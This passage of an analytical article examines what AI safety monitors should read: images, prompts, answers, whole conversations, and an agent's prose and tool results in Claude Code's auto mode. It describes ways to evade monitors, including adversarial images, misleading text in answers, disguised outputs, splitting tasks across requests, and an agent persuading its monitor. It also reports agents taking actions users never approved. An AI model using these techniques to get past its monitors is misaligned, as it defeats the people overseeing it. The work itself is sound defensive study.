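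An attack like this can add many false alarms. If a service handles a million exchanges and its monitor has a 1% false-positive rate, there will be about 10,000 false alarms. If one harmless exchange in a hundred also includes an altered picture, and the monitor flags 80% of those, there will be about 8,000 more. Under Greenblatt's plan of human review and bans, altered pictures could fill the reviewers' queue and get innocent users banned. If the operator raised the threshold in response, more dangerous exchanges would get through. Shi and colleagues also worry that frustrated users might turn safety mechanisms off.

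The attack's main limitation is that it requires access to the monitor's internals. Images that Shi and colleagues made for one monitor set off the others less than 4% of the time, so a company that keeps its monitor private has considerable protection. However, they made each image against a single monitor and considered it an advantage that the images rarely worked on others, since a competitor wouldn't want to disrupt its own service. An attacker who designed images to work on several monitors might succeed more often. Ordinary compression and blurring reduced the attack's success only modestly.

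Leaving images out works better against an attacker who spreads pictures to raise suspicion than against a user seeking dangerous help. The user can move the request from the text to a picture, where a text-only monitor won't see it. The attacker can't influence that monitor because they don't control what other people type. They could still exploit a monitor that let images raise suspicion but never lower it, like the one-way malware detector of Incer and colleagues.

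### Harm that needs both the text and the picture

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether models combine text and images. In one of their examples, the caption "love the way you smell today" is friendly over a picture of roses and insulting over a picture of a skunk. For many hateful memes, annotators made a harmless version, called a benign confounder, by changing only the picture or only the words.

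Half of the test memes are hateful, and a fifth are harmless versions that differ from a hateful meme only in the picture. A text-only monitor has to give both memes in such a pair the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. If all the hateful originals are also in the test set, the monitor is wrong on at least a fifth of the memes, and its accuracy can't exceed 80%. Xu's bound, with a TV of 0.6, is also 80%.

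| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best image-only model | 52.7% |
| Text-only model | 62.8% |
| Best model with text and image | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Giving these 2020 systems the picture added less than 7 points, so removing it would have reduced their accuracy fairly little. They were also far from the 80% that might be possible from text. The accuracy a monitor loses without a channel depends on how well it uses that channel, so the loss from leaving images out should grow as models get better at reading pictures and text together.

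In 2025 models still had difficulty recognising harm that arises from an image and text combined. For *VLSU*, an Apple study, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 categories of harm. People rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. In one pair, a photograph of a rooftop comes with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Either could be innocent, but together they suggest that the user is thinking of suicide.

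Palaskar and colleagues tested general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs of images and text. The models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, they classified between 20% and 55% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among the three ratings. In 34% of their errors on combinations, the models had judged the image and the text correctly on their own. So where the image matters most, a full-view monitor may not catch many more cases than a text-only one, though a monitor trained on such pairs might do better.

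In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 81% of cases correctly from text alone and 65% from text and image together. These scores don't necessarily support dropping images, because the text-only score appears to measure agreement with people's ratings of the text alone. A model can correctly judge "I've always wondered what falling feels like" to be innocent as a sentence and still miss the danger in the exchange.

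Other tests can make text-only monitors look better than they are. According to *VLSBench* (2024), the text in many older image-safety tests already reveals the harm, and models did well on them after simple training on text alone. A designer who used those tests would conclude that images hardly matter. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also warn that a model's safety behaviour can depend on a shortcut through one type of input, and they pair their image cases with text-only ones to expose this.

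*MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts whose full unsafe meaning appears only when the text and image are together. Because every prompt is unsafe, a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score. Palaskar and colleagues found that GLM-4.1V, an open model, classified 99.5% of these prompts correctly. On their own dataset, where about a third of the pairs are unsafe, it got 41% right, not much better than the 33% it would have got by calling everything unsafe.

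These datasets can't be used to estimate how often harm in real traffic depends on the combination of text and image, because their makers deliberately selected such cases. Kiela and colleagues found that when either the text or the image alone made a meme hateful, it was nearly always the text. A provider would have to sample its own conversations to find out how much its monitor would miss without images.

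### Which dangers show in the answer

Greenblatt argued for ignoring images because a monitor could usually recognise a dangerous answer about biological weapons from its text. Chi and colleagues provide some indirect support. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 score of 0.995 on harmful answers about weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alerts that are real, so a score of 0.995 means both were at least 99%. The monitor had the image in this test, but the attack results suggest that it mostly used the answer.

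This makes sense because useful instructions for making a weapon need materials, quantities and steps, most of which have to appear in the answer's text whatever the user uploaded. The evidence is weak, though, because the category covers chemical, nuclear and other weapons as well as biological ones, and nobody in that test was trying to disguise the answer. A user might be able to get an answer that refers to items in the picture without naming them. Text-only tests of monitors that read answers would be stronger evidence.

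For several other harms, the argument fails because the answer means little without the picture.

| Harm | What a text-only monitor might receive |
|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | "Yes, that's fine to use", about an object it can't identify |
| Privacy | A person's name, with no photograph to show that the model identified a stranger |
| Self-harm | Encouragement to try something new, without the rooftop |
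| Hate | A friendly caption, without the picture that turns it into an insult |

Llama Guard 3 Vision specifically covers the privacy example. Meta trained it to treat an attempt to identify a real person from a photograph as unsafe, even if the model gets the name wrong. A monitor without the photograph can't apply that rule reliably, because people often ask about named individuals.

The self-harm example comes from Palaskar and colleagues, who show a model answering the rooftop message with "It's good to try new things". The example of the two cleaning products is a case of dangerous advice. A provider could therefore reasonably use a text-only monitor for biological weapons and a monitor that also sees images for self-harm and dangerous advice.

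### Replacing the picture with a description

A designer can also have a vision-language model describe the image in words. The monitor then reads the description, the user's text and the monitored model's answer, but not the image itself. In the cleaning products example, a good description would name both bottles, so the monitor could work out what "these" are.

Replacing an image with a written description leaves an attacker much less to manipulate. The 3.8 million numbers that Llama Guard 3 Vision receives amount to about 30 million bits at eight bits per colour value, while a 100-word description drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words contains at most about 1,700 bits. The attacker can no longer adjust millions of values that the monitor reads directly, and has to work through what the describing model writes.

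A description may also suit the monitor better, because models' safety training seems to work mainly on text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looked for the parts of vision-language models responsible for refusing harmful requests. Only switching off the neurons linked to harmful text consistently and substantially reduced refusals, whatever the image, while switching off those linked to harmful images had no systematic effect. *MSTS* also found models safer when given prompts as text only. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a 2024 method for protecting chat models, applies this idea by replacing suspect images with written descriptions.

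These findings concern chat models, and a monitor may behave differently. They also don't show how much an automatic description would help. A text prompt written for a test presumably includes everything that matters, while an automatic description might mention "two bottles on a counter" and leave out the labels. Giving the describing model the user's question would help it choose the relevant details, but the attacker writes that question and could use it to manipulate the description.

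An attacker can also target the describing model through the image. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, 500 questions about photographs. It answered 87.4% correctly with the original photographs, 79.0% when the researchers changed each colour value by up to 8, and 51.4% when they set no limit on the changes. They only wanted to make its answers worse. An attacker trying to hide one object would need to cause a more specific error, which may be harder, but might need to succeed with only one picture.

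The picture may also contain written instructions. If the describing model copies them into its description, they reach the monitor as text and can work like any other prompt injection. If the model follows them, its description may be false. The model may also refuse to describe a disturbing picture. GPT-4o sometimes refused when Chi and colleagues asked it to classify harmful content, and they counted those refusals as "unsafe" verdicts. An operator would need a similar rule for missing descriptions and would have to accept the false alarms it caused.

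If the chat model still gets the original picture, an attacker needs an image that the chat model understands and the describing model gets wrong. If the chat model gets only the description too, an attacker gains nothing by hiding something in the picture that the description leaves out. However, the service can then answer questions about an image only as well as the description allows. This might be acceptable for identifying a household product, but it would be a serious loss for someone who wants help reading a detailed chart.

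## Choosing between the prompt, the answer and the whole conversation

Even when a conversation contains only text, a designer has to decide how much of it the monitor should read. An output-only classifier reads only the model's answer, while an exchange classifier also reads the conversation that led to it. A designer can also run two monitors, one for prompts and one for answers.

### The case for reading only the answer

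The user writes the prompt and can present a dangerous request as fiction, an exam question or safety research. This framing can't mislead a monitor that doesn't read the prompt. The harm also lies mostly in the answer, since an alarming prompt does little damage if the model refuses it. To get past a monitor that reads only the answer, an attacker has to make the chat model write something useful but harmless-looking. The attacker can influence the wording of that answer only indirectly.

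Chi and colleagues' text attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision give a rough idea of how much leaving out the prompt helps. An optimised string in the prompt nearly doubled the share of harmful answers that got through, and an output-only classifier would not have received that string. But a string in the answer increased that share far more, and leaving out the prompt does not prevent this second attack.

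Reading answers may also help against unfamiliar attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) left out of the training data. Their output monitors did better on these than on familiar kinds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because a new kind of prompt may still produce a familiar kind of answer, and because some of these jailbreaks made the model's answers worse in ways that looked suspicious.

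Output-only classifiers also read much less text. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer about 600. An output-only classifier would have read about 3% of the text that an exchange classifier would. The saving in compute is probably smaller, because checking an answer repeatedly as the model writes it takes more compute per word than reading the prompt once.

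In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared output-only and exchange classifiers on a single harm, help with making a bomb. They lowered each monitor's threshold until it caught every successful attack, then measured the share of harmless requests the service would refuse at that threshold. They counted a monitor as defeated if that share exceeded 5%. In one attack, a program kept rewording the request until the monitor let the exchange through. In another, the chat model's answer included text designed to mislead the monitor.

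| Monitor | What it read | Harmless requests refused, rewording attack | Harmless requests refused, misleading text in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | Prompt and answer | 5.8% | 37.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | Prompt and answer | 6.5% | 36.5% |
| Monitor built on Mistral 7B | Answer | 0.35% | 30.7% |
| Monitor built on Llama 2 13B | Answer | 0.25% | 65.1% |
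| Monitor built on GPT-4o | Answer | 0% | 100% |

The output-only classifiers withstood the rewording attack and Llama Guard 2 did not, though it only just crossed the 5% line. The monitors also ran on different underlying models, so the missing prompt may not explain the difference. Misleading text in the answer defeated all the monitors, and the one built on GPT-4o, the most capable of these models, did worst.

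Wang and colleagues then built their own exchange classifier on GPT-4o, with formatting that helped it distinguish the material it was judging from its own instructions. It withstood both attacks and refused only 0.12% of harmless requests, although one of 321 existing jailbreaks defeated it. They had repeatedly revised this monitor, but not the others, in response to attacks. A monitor that reads the prompt can therefore resist at least these two attacks.

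### A separate monitor for each side

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built two monitors to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They trained one monitor to read prompts and another to read answers. The answer monitor rescored the answer after every token, so the service could cut it off partway. In a test of a later version on about 10,000 attacks, the cut-off came too late in 1.17% of cases.

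The output monitor could miss harm in an answer that made no sense without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore also trained the input monitor to block any prompt that tried to set up a code or otherwise produce such an answer.

About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the questions in a dangerous field. They were offered up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so no company could have deployed it.

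A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each monitor contributed, using a sample of prompts from the people attacking the prototype. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the chat model alone, 2% with the input monitor added and 0.5% with both monitors. The output monitor therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input monitor missed. These figures measure its value as a second check, not how well it would work alone.

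### Reading the prompt and the answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* two kinds of attack that had got past their implementation of the earlier pair. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so the input monitor didn't recognise it. Others got the chat model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

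A more capable output-only classifier still can't overcome the second kind. If a disguised recipe and a harmless text could have the same wording, Xu's limit applies, and the monitor has to guess. It could flag every answer it can't understand, as Sharma and colleagues instructed some of their comparison monitors to do. That works for an obvious cipher, though it causes some false alarms, but it doesn't work for an answer that reads like ordinary prose and uses innocent words for dangerous things.

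Disguising an answer usually makes it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that combined split requests with disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. They don't find this drop reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less. Under both attacks, a reader could understand the disguised answer without the prompt, so the results don't show how much accuracy an attacker loses when the answer makes sense only with the prompt.

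Their remedy was a single exchange classifier, which judges the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in context as the chat model writes it. They used one of their ordinary input monitors for this, with no special training. To compare the systems, they paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

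| System | How it read the exchange | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Prompt and answer separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | Together | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final system | Together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

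Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older pair were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and finding them took 27 hours on average. Attackers found one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier achieved this without flagging more. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic and the older pair refused 0.073%, though these figures come from different periods.

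### How much the counts can show

The number of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but 13 and 2 are small numbers. A conditional binomial test can check whether chance might explain the difference. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally robust and each query were an independent attempt, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up against the exchange classifier. The chance of two or fewer doing so is:

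0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the older pair's rate to about twice it. If the same rates had held over four times as many queries, attackers would have found 52 and 8 vulnerabilities, and that probability would have been about 0.03.

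The figures for universal jailbreaks are even weaker. Four in 695,000 queries (5.8 per million) is nearly the same rate as one in 226,000 (4.4 per million). The 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, and the people who found the jailbreaks reported their own hours.

The test understates the uncertainty because the queries weren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a skilled attacker who joins only one of the two campaigns could change the result.

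The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output monitor it replaced. The older pair used Claude Haiku 3.5 for prompts and a smaller model for answers, while the exchange classifier used Haiku 3.5 for both. Sharma and colleagues found that larger monitors were consistently more robust, so size may explain some of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues could have tested this by giving the older pair a Haiku-sized output monitor, which would presumably have needed a similar amount of extra compute.

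The two systems also guarded different chat models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because Sharma and colleagues found that robustness depends mainly on the monitors. The difference could favour either system. Opus 4 may refuse more requests on its own, but a more capable model may also write better answers in disguised form, which would make it harder to monitor.

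Both systems had access to the prompt, but the older pair of monitors assessed the prompt and the answer separately. The experiment therefore tests whether assessing them together is better. It can't show how much worse a monitor would do without access to the prompt.

The two-stage system adds some support. A small exchange classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which reduced computation to 28% of what the older pair used. Together, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system had 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.08. Including the final system, which also uses a probe that reads the chat model's internal signals, lowers that probability to about 0.045. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the chat model's computation.

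But these later systems also used newer models than the older pair, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the test. They changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. They also gave attackers sample questions with marking guides, which probably made the attacks better. Attackers needed an average of 33 hours to find a vulnerability in the two-stage system, less than for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

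Some disguised answers can't be understood without the prompt, which is a better reason for reading the two together than the counts are. The counts are consistent with a real benefit, but they are too small and have too many other possible explanations to show how large it is.

### Harm spread over several requests

An exchange classifier that reads only the latest prompt and answer can still miss a harmful project that the user has divided into harmless steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* lists dividing a task this way among the techniques people tried against the prototype. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes 253 harmful tasks that divide easily into about six such steps each. The researchers checked that each step looked harmless by showing it to three monitors without the other steps or the overall task.

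*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much the rest of the conversation helps, using 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations between a user and an agent. In the harmful ones, the user had split the task into between 3 and 13 requests, usually about seven. In one case, the agent drafts what looks like a routine email from a company's IT department, and only later steps reveal that the user is collecting employees' passwords.

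They also tested prompt injection, using cases where the agent followed an instruction planted in a tool result and cases where it refused. All the monitors ran on Gemma 4 26B. The catch rates below are the highest each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUROC, split requests | Catch rate, split requests | AUROC, prompt injection | Catch rate, prompt injection |
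|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The agent's action | 90.4% | 78.4% | 92.1% | 81.5% |
| Whole conversation | What the requests add up to | 96.0% | 95.6% | 52.1% | None within the limit |
| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 95.2% | 94.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

The top and bottom rows make the fairest comparison, because both monitors judged the agent's action and ran equally often. The monitor given the whole conversation missed 5.7% of split requests, compared with 21.6% for the other. It also caught nearly all the prompt injections.

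The middle row shows how extra context can mislead a monitor. The planted instruction appears in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys it, and a monitor that judged the overall content couldn't distinguish the two outcomes. It flagged at least 63% of the cases where the agent refused. An operator may want to know about a planted instruction even when it fails, but this monitor would have interrupted most of the agents that behaved correctly.

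Monitors that read the whole conversation also tended to flag split requests too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. Even the monitor in the bottom row did this in only 43% of harmful cases, because it often flagged preparatory steps. A monitor that reacts to preparation could stop people whose plans are innocent, even if it also stops attackers earlier.

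A cumulative monitor also needs more computation. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages for a conversation of *n* equally long messages. For a 70-message conversation, that is 2,485 messages, compared with 70 for a monitor that reads each message on its own. Storing earlier computations can avoid much of this repeated work. Designers can also use a small model, since Pramod and colleagues found that monitors with as few as 2 billion parameters still had an AUROC of at least 90% on split requests when they read everything.

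These results have several limits. The false-positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the rate Cunningham and colleagues set for their monitors, and the advantage of reading the whole conversation could be larger or smaller at their lower rate. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues point out that their benchmark doesn't measure robustness against a deliberate adversary. An attacker who knew that the monitor read the whole conversation could fill it with reassuring material, or start a new conversation for each step of the attack.

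In the second case, reading the whole conversation helps no more than reading a single message. Pramod and colleagues describe the same problem when one agent hands each step to a different agent, and recommend monitoring the agent that gives the orders, because its record contains every step. The equivalent for a chat service would be monitoring a record of each user's conversations, but that raises privacy concerns, and a user with several accounts could avoid it.

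### Matching what the monitor reads to the harm

A designer can settle much of this choice by asking whether a knowledgeable person who read only the answer could tell it was dangerous.

| Harm | What the monitor needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed weapons instructions in plain language | Answer | The materials, quantities and steps appear in the text |
| The same instructions in disguise | Prompt and answer | The prompt may explain what the words mean |
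| Bad safety advice, such as "Yes, you can mix those" | Prompt and answer | The question says what "those" are |
| Disclosure of personal data | Prompt, answer and sometimes stored records | An address may belong to the user or to somebody else |
| A harmful project split into harmless requests | Whole conversation | No single request reveals the aim |
| The same project split between conversations | Records of the user's other conversations | No single conversation reveals the aim |

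Weapons instructions appear twice because the right choice depends on the attacker as well as the harm. An output-only classifier should catch most unskilled attackers who ask for such instructions, and because it doesn't see their prompts, they can't use them to argue against a correct verdict. Against attackers who can get the chat model to disguise its answers, the provider needs either an exchange classifier or an input monitor that blocks attempts to set up a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues' results weakly favour the exchange classifier. The researchers suggest that a provider could also run an output-only classifier beside it, but they didn't test that combination.

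For split requests, a cheap monitor that checks each message separately is unlikely to work well as a first filter. The attacker has chosen each request to look harmless, so this monitor may never pass the conversation to a second one that reads the history. The first monitor has to read the history too, so any saving has to come from making that monitor smaller.

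## Hiding an agent's own words and tool results from its monitor

The monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does not read the agent's explanations of what it is doing or the results of its tool calls.

The monitor is part of Claude Code's auto mode, where it approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, so many users had probably stopped reading them closely.

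The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results and everything the agent writes in prose, including the descriptions attached to tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, the monitor also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, and settings that list the services an organisation trusts.

### One action through both stages

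Suppose a user on a shared computing cluster types "cancel my job". The agent lists the jobs on the cluster, picks the one with the closest name and tries to cancel it. Anthropic adapted this example from a log of its own agents' misbehaviour.

Tools that only read or search files run without review by the monitor. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The cancellation is a shell command, so the monitor has to judge it.

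The monitor receives the words "cancel my job", the command that listed the jobs, and the command that would cancel one of them. It doesn't receive the list or anything the agent said about having found the right job.

In the first stage, the monitor is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. The action runs if the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the monitor reviews the same material in a second stage, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then looks for exceptions, then asks whether the user authorised it. One of the rules covers jobs that the agent didn't create, and "cancel my job" doesn't name a particular job, so the monitor should block the cancellation.

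The agent gets the refusal and the reason for it, and can ask the user which job they meant. If the user replies with a job number, the monitor reads that reply and can match the number to the command. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to decide.

### How an agent can persuade its monitor

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had already implicitly approved the action, or that the job definitely belonged to the user, and the monitor might accept either claim as true.

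An agent can mislead its monitor without being dishonest. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and goes further than the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection redirects it, or it has a harmful aim of its own. An overeager agent has no hostile reasoning to reveal. Its explanation will be sincere, and will usually be persuasive because it makes the action sound like sensible problem-solving.

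*Gaming the Judge* suggests that the worry is justified. But the researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning on purpose, and the judges assessed whether the agent had succeeded, not whether it had done anything dangerous. An honest agent's ordinary explanations may sway a monitor much less.

Removing the agent's prose still leaves some text it wrote, because its commands can contain file names, comments and messages that it chose. The problem is more serious when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions then appear in the second agent's record as the user's message, so the monitor would treat them as the user's wishes. Anthropic deals with this by having the monitor check the task when it is delegated, while the record still shows what the user asked for. The monitor also reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent.

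An attacker may also be able to influence the monitor through CLAUDE.md. Anthropic doesn't let the monitor read its trust settings from the project folder, because someone could put their own exceptions in a repository (a shared store of code) that other people download. But the monitor reads the project's CLAUDE.md, which may come from the same repository. A designer who removes a channel should check whether anyone who could write to it can also write to the channels that remain.

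### Tool results and the loss of provenance

If the monitor never reads tool results, an instruction planted in a web page can't address it directly. The instruction can still redirect the agent, which does read the page, but the monitor then judges whatever the agent tries to do. (A separate screen also checks tool results for planted instructions before they reach the agent.)

Anthropic argues that the monitor rarely needs the tool results. In its example, a file contains an instruction to send a project's secret settings to an outside address. The monitor doesn't receive the file, but it can still flag the action because the user never asked the agent to send the secrets anywhere.

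As with Greenblatt's argument for ignoring images, hiding an agent's words and tool results works only when the danger is visible in what the monitor still reads. It fails when a command is dangerous only because of a fact in a tool result.

One such drawback, which Anthropic admits, is that the monitor can't tell where a value came from. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in the cluster's list or made it up. The monitor would receive the same record either way, so by Xu's bound it could only guess.

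The monitor can still avoid harm by blocking both, but then it interrupts agents that were right. Suppose agents pick the correct job in 950 of 1,000 cancellations. A monitor that can't tell good choices from bad must block the 950 correct cancellations, allow the 50 wrong ones, or do some of each. A monitor that could see the job list could do much better, provided nobody had planted anything in the list.

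The agent can also have evidence that a repository is public when the monitor doesn't. Sending confidential code to a private repository is often routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. According to Anthropic's documentation, the monitor treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or other evidence reaches the monitor. The agent can run a command that reports the repository as public, but when Claude Code itself sends the monitor its input, it leaves out that command's output, so the user has to say in a message that the repository is public.

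### Comparing what the monitor reads

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs before settling on this one.

| What the monitor read | Reported result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's prose and tool results | Worse on the set of overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

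The second row is direct evidence that a real monitor can do better with less information, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. If length is the main problem, a more capable model might cope with the full record, whereas a framing problem would give designers more reason to keep the agent's prose hidden.

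Anthropic published no figures for these variants, so it is hard to say how much the choice matters. The set of overeager actions has only 52 cases. If two versions disagreed on five of them and the same version was right each time, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Getting below 5% would take at least six such disagreements, a difference of nearly 12 percentage points.

The comparison also seems to have added the prose and the tool results together, so it doesn't show which caused the decline. The prose could be responsible for all of it, and the tool results could be useful by themselves. Testing each separately would have settled this.

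A monitor that reads only tool calls has no information about what the user wanted. Without false-positive rates, nobody can tell whether it missed fewer dangerous actions because it detected them better or because it blocked more of everything. In practice it would have irritated users by blocking actions they had explicitly requested.

### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic tested the chosen version on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor.

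| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the first stage would have blocked about 850 actions, and the second stage cleared all but about 40 of them. This made the monitor usable, but the second stage also cleared dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These account for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate on overeager actions.

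The 17% is about nine actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused one or someone had flagged one afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a monitor to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor interpreted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the monitor's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The monitor had the user's message and misinterpreted it, so showing it the agent's own words and tool results probably wouldn't have prevented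 many of these errors.

The agent receives a reason with each refusal, so it may get more than one try. If each try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three tries 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because a monitor that has blocked one action is likely to block a similar one, and Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach. A determined agent could still learn from the reasons.

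### The August 2026 data

Anthropic published more data in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when it made auto mode the default for several of its plans. A research company paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the tester refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

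The testers became less careful as they went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The result is good evidence that the monitor does better than a person who approves requests with little attention, at least when the danger is obvious. It doesn't show how the monitor compares with a monitor that reads everything.

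Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work they were doing.

The test most relevant to the choice of inputs came from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and told Anthropic which ones succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks,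 the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The added context included the state of the repository. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, the monitor now receives a report of which changes the user hasn't committed. Before code leaves the machine, the monitor checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Such facts had been available only in tool results. Providing them directly replaces some of the missing information without exposing the monitor to whole files and web pages, and an attacker has very little room to plant an instruction in a label such as "public".

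This fits the earlier comparison, in which adding all the prose and tool results made the monitor worse. Adding a few well-chosen facts may help the monitor even if adding the full record distracts it. But the two tests used different attacks and different versions of the monitor, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the change, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall.

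A separate prompt injection test by a company called Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about the monitor, because the models already resisted almost every attack and left it almost nothing to stop. Testers tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode's protections switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

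The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test didn't include an adaptive attacker. On 26 August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a prompt injection that got past auto mode in up to 80% of a small number of attempts.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, usually with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as the monitor. It warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

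### A harder test from outside

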